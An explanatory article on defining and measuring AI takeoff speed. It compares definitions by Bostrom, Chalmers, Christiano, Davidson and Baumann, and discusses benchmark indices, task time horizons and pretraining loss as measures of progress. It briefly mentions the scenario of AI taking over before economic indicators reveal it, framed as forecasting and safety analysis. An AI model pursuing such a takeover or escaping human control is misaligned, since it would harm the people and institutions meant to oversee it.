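# How AI takeoff speed is defined and measured

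## What takeoff is, and what any definition of its speed must fix

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability, or modest influence, to vastly greater ability or influence. The research group AI Impacts, in *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), describes it as a move from "a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one". AI Impacts adds that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. The speed matters because it determines how long people have to notice a danger and respond. Writers have called takeoff fast or slow for more than two decades, often while measuring different things.

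### Where the words came from

The idea of AI takeoff is older than the term. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) starts from a 1965 passage in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" but did not say how long it would take. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, used "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected each round of improvement to take less time than the last. Five years later, in a mailing-list message titled *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a "hard takeoff"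 and a "soft takeoff", also without giving numbers.

Writers soon put numbers on the duration of takeoff, but their numbers differed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, defined a hard takeoff in the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) as a mind's transition from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to strong transhumanity or superintelligence "over the course of days or hours". Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, suggested that a hard takeoff would take less than 100 hours, without obvious precursors, and that a soft one would take years. In *AI Takeoff*, a wiki entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, a hard takeoff may last minutes, days or months. A three-month transition is therefore hard by the wiki entry's definition but too slow by Yudkowsky's or Vinge's.

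Other pairs of words followed: slow and fast, gradual and sudden, continuous and discontinuous. Issawiki's *Continuous takeoff* lists "slow", "soft" and "gradual" as other names for a continuous takeoff, but notes that views under that heading differ in their details. The AI researcher Paul Christiano shifted the meaning further in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), using "fast" for a breakthrough within a small group and "slow" for a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Used this way, the words describe the shape of progress and where it happens. A slow takeoff in this sense can be very quick, since it ends in growth that keeps accelerating, as the introductory site AISafety.info points out. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes this usage and favors "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

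### The five parts of a definition

In 2020 Matthew Barnett compiled the definitions of takeoff he knew of, about a dozen in all. He explained that people would argue for slow or fast takeoff, but when he asked for an operationalization (a statement precise enough for observers to agree whether the thing had happened), they described something quite different from what he had expected. Some of the definitions have almost nothing in common. One is the point beyond which existing models of progress stop working. Another is "no takeoff", the view that economic growth will never accelerate to something like 30% a year. Barnett notes that a person can hold this view and still expect superintelligent computers.

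A definition of takeoff speed must specify five things: the quantity measured, the starting mark, the ending mark, the clock, and the unit observed, which may be a single AI project or the whole world. The table breaks down five definitions this way. One, from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), counts the years from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Another, proposed by Tobias Baumann and included in Barnett's catalogue, measures how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises.

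| Definition | Quantity | Start | End | Clock | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Intelligence | Prehuman or human-equivalent | Strong transhumanity or superintelligence | Calendar time | One mind |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Intelligence | Roughly human level | Far beyond humanity's combined intellect | Calendar time | One system |
| Christiano, 2018 | World output | First doubling within four years | First doubling within one year | Years per doubling | World economy |
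| Davidson, 2023 | Share of cognitive tasks AI could automate | 20% | 100% | Calendar time | All AI systems together |
| Baumann | AI's share of economic activity | None named | None named | Calendar, economic or political time | World economy |

Much of the difficulty lies in defining the marks. Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do about what a capable person can do across cognitive tasks. Davidson requires it to perform virtually all such tasks as well as a human professional, and counts as cognitive any part of a job that the brain does or that someone could do remotely. A plumber's diagnosis of a leak would count. Yudkowsky had already called "human-equivalence" an "ambiguous and arguable definition" in 2001.

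Superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, is no more precisely defined, because someone must decide how much better counts as "far better". The 2001 glossary includes one suggested scale, on which a "transhuman" mind has three or four times the capacity of a human, a superintelligence has a hundred or a thousand times, and a "Power" has billions or trillions of times the computing power of everyone on Earth. Suppose an AI starts at one human's capacity and doubles every month. It passes four times human capacity after two months and a thousand times after about ten, but needs more than five years to reach a billion times the capacity of eight billion people. Although the AI improves at the same rate throughout, the length of its takeoff depends on which level is chosen as the endpoint.

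Moving the start has a similar effect. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a forum version of his work, Davidson gave about a 25% chance that AI would go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to 100% in less than a year, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. When he set both marks by tasks in AI research instead, the chance fell to about 10%. He expects AI to automate its own field early, so it would reach the 20% mark in AI research before reaching it in the whole economy, and the measured period would start sooner.

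Some definitions do without start and end marks. Baumann wanted to avoid thresholds such as "human-level" because AI will probably surpass people in some domains long before others. Davidson considers a similar wording in his longer *Takeoff speeds report*: how quickly AI improves as AI systems collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. These definitions avoid the arbitrary choice of two marks, but only until someone needs a single value for the speed. If the rate changes over time, getting that value requires choosing a period to average over, and the start and end of that period are also marks.

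Most authors measure takeoff in calendar time without comment. Baumann also allows economic time, which adjusts for the rate of growth, and political time, which adjusts for the rate of social change. The choice can matter a great deal, because five calendar years cover a quarter of a doubling in an economy that doubles every twenty years but five doublings in one that doubles every year. Barnett also mentions a proposal to count the work needed to make AI systems safe, which is closer to what many people care about but harder to measure.

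Early usage left the unit of takeoff open. In 1998, Vinge thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff spread across many small distributed systems. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) describes a single AI rewriting its own code. The economist Robin Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky, expected no project to pull far ahead of the rest. Barnett classifies Hanson's view as "slow", even though Hanson's model has the world economy doubling in months.

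### Doubling times and effective compute

Several of these measures use doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, has lately grown by about 3% a year, which gives a doubling time of 23 or 24 years. At 20% a year, the doubling time is just under four years.

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. An economy of 100 units that doubles every twenty years reaches 200 in year 20, 400 in year 40 and 800 in year 60. Growth is hyperbolic when each doubling takes a constant fraction of the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes twenty years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same economy reaches 200 in year 20, 400 in year 30, 800 in year 35 and 1,600 in year 37.5. The intervals 20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … add up to 40, so mathematically output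 becomes infinite in year 40. No real economy can do that, so a hyperbolic curve can describe growth only until some limit slows it.

Exponential growth follows dy/dt = m·y, where y is the quantity and m is a constant. Hyperbolic growth follows dy/dt = m·y^(1+a) with a greater than zero, so each doubling is shorter than the last by a factor of 2^a. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky used the exponential equation to show what changes when an AI's improvements feed back into its ability to improve itself. The total return on a fixed investment grows linearly, y = m·t, whereas reinvested returns compound. He concluded that such a process should either stall or accelerate sharply, and that steady, moderate progress would need an unlikely coincidence. One reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation can't distinguish fast growth from slow until someone estimates m. The objection is right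 about the equation, since exponential or hyperbolic growth can still take centuries to produce much change, but Yudkowsky had other grounds for his conclusion.

Effective compute is a measure of the resources that go into training an AI. Developers can improve a system with more computing power or with algorithms that use the power better, and effective compute puts both on one scale by multiplying them. In Davidson's illustration, one arithmetic operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. A training run of 1,000 units in 2025 would then count as 10,000 units at the 2020 standard. Physical computing power is itself a product of money and hardware quality, so for the largest training run:

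effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Suppose that in one year software efficiency doubles, operations per dollar rise by half and spending doubles. Effective compute then grows sixfold, and at that pace a 10,000-fold increase takes a little over five years. If spending stops growing, the yearly factor falls to three and the same increase takes more than eight years. To estimate takeoff speed, an author guesses how much more effective compute the ending mark needs than the starting mark, then calculates how long that increase would take at the expected growth rate. This method assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 methods, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Davidson lists this assumption among the limits of his framework. If a discovery made possible something the old methods could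 not do at any scale, its effect could not be expressed as an increase in effective compute.

### One history, several speeds

The same takeoff can be judged fast or slow depending on the definition, as a hypothetical history shows. In January 2031, AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and in January 2041 it can automate all of them. World output grows at 3% a year through 2036, doubles over the four years from 2037 to 2040, grows briskly in 2041 and doubles again during 2042. One company's system reaches human level on 3 January 2041 and is superintelligent by 6 January.

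This takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion, which requires a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast by the bands in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, and hard by the definition in Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary. It has no clear classification under Vinge's talk, because three days is well under 100 hours but the world has had ten years of obvious precursors. The takeoff lasts ten years by Davidson's measure, and he gave about an 80% chance that it would be shorter.

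Now suppose the AI systems have the same abilities on the same dates, but regulators keep them out of most workplaces until the end of 2041, so that output grows at 3% a year until then and doubles in 2042. No four-year doubling comes first, so the takeoff is fast by Christiano's criterion too. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, argues that even without such regulation, steady technical progress can produce a sudden jump in output if AI is a small part of the economy until shortly before it becomes transformative.

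### Speed and timelines

Takeoff speed is how long takeoff lasts, while a timeline is a forecast of when it begins or when some milestone arrives. Good's 1965 paper gives a timeline but no speed. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Takeoffs from 2030 to 2031 and from 2060 to 2061 are equally fast, while one from 2030 to 2045 starts early but is slow. The complaint about the word "slow" was partly that people hear it as a prediction that AI is far off.

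When AGI arrives and how fast takeoff goes are separate questions, but their answers may well be linked, in either direction. Davidson argues in the *Takeoff speeds report* that if the amount of training AGI requires is held fixed, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because the weaker systems that precede it do less to speed up research. If that amount varies, the relationship reverses. If AGI is easy to build, it comes early, and takeoff is also faster because developers have a smaller gap to cross and more room to cross it just by spending more. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* disputes this second relationship and presents a case that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if timelines are short.

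What a timeline implies about takeoff also depends on where takeoff is defined to start and end. If a forecaster expects human-level AI in 2041, that is when takeoff begins under Bostrom's definition and roughly when it ends under Davidson's. Davidson knew about this difference, but he chose the earlier period because he thought there was more disagreement about how long it would take to get from AI that is below human level but already has a huge impact to AI at human level.

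## Time from human-level AI to superintelligence

The best-known definition of takeoff speed comes from *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom measures the calendar time between roughly human-level AI and "strong superintelligence". The period begins when a machine roughly matches a representative human adult who has the information sources and technological aids of a developed country. It ends when the machine reaches "a level of intelligence vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal". Bostrom fixes both thresholds at 2014 levels, so later gains in human ability do not change them.

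A system that outperformed every individual expert could still be in the middle of its takeoff, because the endpoint is measured against everyone's combined abilities. During takeoff, the system may pass what Bostrom calls the "crossover", after which its own work drives most of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, uses Google to show how far an ordinary company is from that point. If Google made searching 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they would save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 0.05% faster.

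### Three bands of human response

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He chose these bands according to how much people could do in response. Over decades, governments could try one policy after another, train experts, build new security systems and negotiate treaties. Over months or years, they would have some chance to respond, but they would mostly have to use existing institutions and would have too little time to solve complicated coordination problems. In a takeoff of hours or days, the outcome would depend almost entirely on earlier preparations. People might still be able to take a simple or rehearsed action, which Bostrom compares to flicking open the "nuclear suitcase".

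Bostrom's bands describe how much people could do during a takeoff more than how fast machines improve, which helps explain why the bands are so wide and why none of them covers a takeoff of three weeks. They also depend on people knowing that a takeoff has begun. Bostrom expects news of a slow takeoff to get out, but thinks a project might keep a moderate one secret. If outsiders learned of a two-year takeoff after twenty months, they would have four months left to act.

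### Chalmers's two steps

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers split the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence into two steps. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Chalmers argued that AI+ would come soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He defined "soon after" as within decades, though he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable.

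Chalmers gave a different reason for each step, so one could be slow and the other quick. He expected developers to get from AI to AI+ by improving whatever method had produced AI. For the step from AI+ to AI++, he relied on I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. If the first human-level AI is an emulation of a human brain, making the emulation more accurate would not make it more intelligent. AI+ might then be delayed until developers found another method, yet AI++ could still follow within months of AI+. Bostrom's single interval would not distinguish this case from steady progress over the same total time.

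Chalmers also attached the condition "absent defeaters", meaning no disasters, disinclination or active prevention. If governments halted AI development for ten years just after it reached human level, takeoff as Bostrom defines it would take ten years longer, but Chalmers's claim about how soon superintelligence follows would not be affected. Two forecasters can therefore give different numbers just because one is predicting what will happen and the other what would happen if nobody intervened.

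Both authors need a scale of intelligence, but neither has one. Chalmers conceded that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Rescaling doesn't change the number of days between two events, which is one reason to measure a duration instead of a rate of improvement. But it can change which event counts as "vastly greater", since a thousandfold lead on an ordinary scale is only three steps on a scale of powers of ten. Chalmers suggests requiring a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100, on a scale where people would reasonably call that multiple superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, instead bases the margin on the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

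### When abilities are uneven

A single date for human-level AI makes sense only if machines gain the various human abilities at about the same time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, wrote in 2026 that this seemed possible when people could imagine AI progressing smoothly from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level. But AI's abilities have turned out to be "highly jagged", and Toner concludes that AI may meet similar-sounding definitions of AGI at widely separated dates. Serious people had declared AGI achieved in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was a decade or more away.

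In September 2026 OpenAI presented its model GPT-6 Astra as the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a threshold.

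Naming a test would not have settled when AI reached human level. In the same evaluation, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The benchmark requires an AI to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. If the threshold for human level had been 90%, Astra would have passed only with the adapter. AI's abilities are even more uneven in mathematics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes AI helping to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, while human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

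Tobias Baumann argues in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* that because AI's abilities are uneven, it will be far better than people at most intellectual tasks by the time it matches them at its weakest. Human-level AI would then mark the end of the transition, rather than its beginning. The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed the same difficulty. Bostrom had imagined a human-level machine that quickly gets smarter by reading the internet, and one participant asked why it would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level.

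Chalmers's paper contains a partial answer, which is to track particular capacities instead of general intelligence. His argument requires only two capacities. The first, such as programming, must increase the ability to create systems with more of it, and the second must be one that people care about and that rises with the first. Each capacity would then have its own takeoff. Chalmers thought an explosion was more plausible in the capacity to do science than in the capacity to be happy. Tracking capacities separately works better for systems with uneven abilities, but it gives up the single number that made Bostrom's definition attractive.

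### One trajectory, nine durations

The measured length of a takeoff depends heavily on which marks are chosen for its start and end. Suppose AI outperforms a typical adult at most cognitive tasks in January 2030. By January 2034 it matches professionals at nearly all of them, but it still learns poorly on the job. Developers fix that in January 2036, and AI now does at least as well as a typical adult at every cognitive task. Because it is already far ahead on other tasks, it beats the best human at every task by May 2036. It equals humanity's combined intellect in September 2036 and vastly exceeds it in January 2039. The table gives the length of the takeoff for each pair of marks.

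| Clock starts when AI… | Until AI beats the best human at every task | Until AI equals humanity's combined intellect | Until AI vastly exceeds humanity's combined intellect |
|---|---|---|---|
| outperforms a typical adult at most tasks | 6 years 4 months | 6 years 8 months | 9 years |
| matches professionals at nearly all tasks | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 8 months | 5 years |
| has no task left at which a typical adult is better | 4 months | 8 months | 3 years |

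The longest duration is 27 times the shortest, although the machines and dates are the same. The right-hand column uses Bostrom's finish point, but "roughly human-level" could reasonably mean any of the three rows, so a reader who follows his definition could report three years or nine. All nine durations fall in his moderate band, but only because the band is wide enough to include situations that would leave a legislature with very different options.

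The choice of starting point can change which band a takeoff falls into. If AI had reached strong superintelligence three days after overcoming its last weakness, the takeoff would be fast measured from that point but moderate, at about six years, measured from January 2030.

### Diluted definitions of AGI

The choice of starting point also distorts comparisons between people's forecasts. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra argues in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026) that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder version of it. This makes the takeoff they expect from AGI to radical superintelligence look longer. In the example above, someone who applies "AGI" to the 2030 system will forecast a nine-year takeoff, while someone who reserves the term for the 2036 system will forecast a three-year takeoff, even though both expect strong superintelligence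 in January 2039. Adding each person's takeoff length to their AGI date reveals the agreement, provided they also mean the same thing by superintelligence.

Cotra thinks the dispute is partly about what will happen, not just about definitions. She suspects that many people who worry little about extinction from AI expect even full automation of scientific research to speed up technology only modestly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that unclear definitions explain some of the disagreement among AGI forecasts, but that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often still differ widely.

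One remedy is to choose a starting point that is harder to weaken. In January 2026, Cotra proposed one in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. It is reached when a population of AI systems, with the chips, robots and power plants it needs, could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years, and guessed that many people who say AGI already exists would find that forecast absurd. The milestone is far more demanding than Bostrom's starting point, and it depends on how widely people have deployed AI as well as on what AI can do. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and nobody is sure whether the AI systems could manage without them, so her milestone narrows the range of possible starting dates but doesn't settle on one.

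Cotra's other response is to judge takeoff by its effects outside computers, such as the speed of progress in physical technology. Toner likewise recommends vivid milestones for the end of takeoff, such as a civilization whose energy output grows tenfold every year.

### Counting work instead of days

Some critics accept Bostrom's start and end points for takeoff but object to measuring the interval between them in calendar time. They argue that safety depends on how the work needed to align AI systems (to make them reliably pursue what people intend) compares with the time available, and that calendar time is a poor guide to this. For example, 500 alignment researchers would supply 1,000 researcher-years of work during a two-year takeoff. If AI tools made each of them ten times as productive, they would supply the equivalent of 2,500 researcher-years during a six-month takeoff. The shorter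 takeoff would then be safer, as long as the task was the same size in both cases.

Nobody knows how large the task is. It might take 500 researcher-years or 50,000, and it might grow as the systems become more capable. Some of the work may be impossible until the dangerous systems exist, and some experiments take a fixed time however many researchers are available. No one can therefore measure the transition to superintelligence against this task in advance, and perhaps not even afterwards.

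### Baumann's alternative

Besides changing how time is measured, Baumann replaces human-level AI and superintelligence as the endpoints. He suggests measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to grow from, say, 10% to 90% of the world economy. Barnett's summary of the definition omits these percentages. Ordinary software and automation do not count, because the systems must make autonomous decisions in some relevant sense. The 50% point could even define human-level AI, though Baumann admits that this would be a nonstandard use of the term.

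He also suggests comparing the time from 10% to 50% with the time from 50% to 90%. Between 10% and 90%, the ratio of AI's output to everyone else's rises from one-ninth to nine, an 81-fold increase. If the ratio doubles every year, this takes about 6.3 years, half of it on each side of 50%. A shorter second half therefore means that AI's relative growth has sped up.

Baumann would measure this rise in calendar, economic or political time. He assumes the world economy doubles about every 20 years, so a two-year takeoff in which output doubled every year would last 40 years in economic time. Ten years of political time pass when the relative power of individuals, institutions and values changes ten times as much as it does in an average year today. He finds it plausible that AI's takeoff will be quick in calendar time but much slower in economic and political time.

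Measuring takeoff in economic or political time also has problems. Economic time breaks down when growth is zero or negative. Political time depends on how political change accumulates. If change follows a steady trend, ten times one year's change takes ten ordinary years. If it follows a random walk, as Baumann notes, net change grows only with the square root of time, so the same amount takes a hundred years.

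Measuring AI's share of the economy solves the problem of uneven abilities. If a system is brilliant at proofs but poor at running a shop, nobody has to decide when it has become "human-level", because its strengths and weaknesses both affect how much of the economy it runs. The measure works equally well for one dominant system and for thousands of specialized ones.

This measure is hard to apply, however. People and AI systems often produce things together, and Baumann concedes that their contributions may be difficult to separate, though he thinks people can judge this reasonably well by intuition. Falling prices can also distort the measure. If AI took over nearly all translation and competition cut the price by 99%, AI's share of economic activity measured in money would barely rise. For capable systems that nobody deploys, Baumann would count the activity AI could take over if people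 let it, which brings back the need to judge abilities directly.

The most serious objection is that AI might take over before Baumann's measurement period begins, which is when AI's share of the economy reaches 10%. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that a takeover might come before economic growth accelerates. If so, it might also come before AI reaches that share.

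### Why calendar time still matters

Bostrom's measure is based on what a system can do, whether or not anyone sells its services, so it can be used to detect a takeoff inside a single laboratory that no economic statistic would show. Someone with access would still have to test the system, and the tests would need agreed thresholds.

Calendar time is also the right measure for Bostrom's purpose. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years and force a series of hard-to-reverse decisions. That period might count as long in economic time, but a parliament would still have only a few years of sittings in which to make those decisions, and faster growth would not by itself shorten treaty negotiations. Baumann's case for other measures is strongest if decision-makers speed up too, as in his example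 of a world that runs 20 times faster because of brain emulation or biological enhancement. As long as unenhanced people are in charge, the number of months they have is worth knowing, and a forecast of it is usable if it also states which tasks mark the start of the period and how large a lead over humanity marks the end.

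## Which quantity is supposed to take off

Saying when a takeoff happens requires choosing a quantity that rises during it. Bostrom's definition uses intelligence, which has no agreed scale, so forecasters instead plot AI's test scores, the length of tasks it can finish, how well it predicts text, the computing power behind it, its developers' revenue, or the technology it helps produce. These quantities have different units and have not sped up at the same times.

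### Benchmark scores and the Epoch index

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is usually the percentage a system solves. The unit is clear, but once a system solves nearly every problem, further improvement barely raises the score. Two systems of very different ability can also both score zero if the test is very hard.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so that harder tests can separate the best models after the easier ones have stopped doing so. The writer Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, counts 37 benchmarks in it. Epoch gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses the values that best fit this curve:

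expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. These gains of 23, 15 and 7 percentage points count as equal increases in capability only because Epoch chose this curve. A different curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

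The zero and the size of a point are also conventions. Epoch AI first scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2.7, then changed the scale so that the same model scores 150. GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March 2026, scores 158.55 on the current scale. That is about 6% higher than GPT-5's score, but it doesn't mean the model is 6% more capable, because the percentage would change with the scale.

Trends in the index also depend on which tests go into it. The best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two, and Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024. Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration and found none in an index made from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that developers had not targeted such restricted conditions in their recent reinforcement learning, the stage of training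 in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success.

### Task time horizons

METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do, uses a more intuitive unit, the 50% time horizon. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. Episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, so it should solve about half of the software tasks that take people that long. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and anyone who needs reliable results would have to give it much shorter tasks.

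METR times people on each task and fits a curve that relates an AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with that logarithm. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

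The growth rate is more dependable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis treated uncertainty in how long tasks take people. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting Opus 4.5's anywhere from about two hours to eleven. Such an error would leave the doubling time unchanged because it multiplies every horizon by the same factor.

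That protection fails if the error grows over time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from ECI scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for AI on their own internal work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds that the gap is widening. If so, the length of real tasks AI can complete is growing more slowly than the benchmark trend implies. Long horizons are also expensive to test, because someone must write tasks that take weeks and pay people to attempt them. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

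### An explosion on one scale, a straight line on another

Suppose an AI's time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months.

| Years from start | Time horizon | Gain during the year | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 1 | 8 hours | 7 hours | 3 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 56 hours | 6 |
| 3 | 512 hours | 448 hours | 9 |

The curve gets steeper over time when plotted in hours, with the third year adding seven times as much as everything before it. On a log scale, where each doubling takes up the same height, it is a straight line that rises by three doublings a year. Both plots are correct. Eight hours is twice as long as four, but a system with an eight-hour horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable as one with a four-hour horizon. Ability is accelerating if it rises in proportion to hours, but not if it rises by the same amount with each doubling, and the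 data aren't enough to determine which is true.

The choice of quantity affects even a simple comparison of speeds. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's estimated doubling time fell from 7 months to about 3.5 for recent models. Progress became twice as fast when measured in doublings per year, but the yearly growth factor rose from 3.3 to about 10, which sounds like three times as fast.

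Scores that only rank systems carry even less information. If all anyone knows is that model B beats A and C beats B, then 1, 2, 3 is as good a set of scores as 1, 2, 100, and "twice as capable" has no meaning. Some facts stay the same under any change of scale, including the order of the systems and the date on which one of them first passes a particular test. If the rate of progress abruptly triples on one scale, it also triples at that moment on every smooth rescaling, because the conversion between the two scales is the same just before the jump as just after it. But gradual acceleration can disappear on a different scale, as in the table.

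### Years of progress at the old pace

A common repair is to convert a gain into the time it would once have taken:

years of progress = gain ÷ yearly gain in a base period

For example, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, compared Anthropic models with the same date on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, and found gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. Weeks are easier to grasp than index points and don't depend on the size of a point, but they do depend on the base period used to calculate the trend. At half that trend, the same gap would equal about six weeks.

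Because ECI's growth rate nearly doubled in 2024, a year of progress at the later pace equals nearly two years at the earlier one. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a running thread begun that year, shows how such comparisons can mislead. OpenAI's pace of model improvement about doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but the leading edge of the industry did not speed up fourfold, because each company had only one of the doublings. METR's estimate that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace. The speed-up would look much smaller relative to the pace OpenAI had already reached.

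### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that AI companies usually keep secret. A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. Lower is better, but real text is never fully predictable, so the loss has a lower limit above zero.

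In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), considers progress in this kind of prediction key to understanding AI's advances. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the post gives GPT-3.5 a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and says that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per piece of text, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. No one could have predicted from those two percentages that the later model would produce new mathematics.

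Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the record for METR. It covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give speedups of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

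Much of this ratio comes from the choice of base period. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out within about a year of each other, and the 2026 pace is at most about twice as fast as that. This earlier baseline is weak because it relies on two rounded figures, but a period when loss barely changed isn't a neutral baseline either.

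The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into pieces.

A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean sevenfold faster progress in anything else, because equal drops in loss can require very different increases in effective compute. Suppose loss cannot fall below 0.5, and each doubling of effective compute removes 5% of the loss above that floor. Going from 0.9 to 0.8 then takes about 49 times as much effective compute, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 takes about 240 times as much.

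Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, makes this point in a reply for Anthropic, and the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives figures from it for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
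| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

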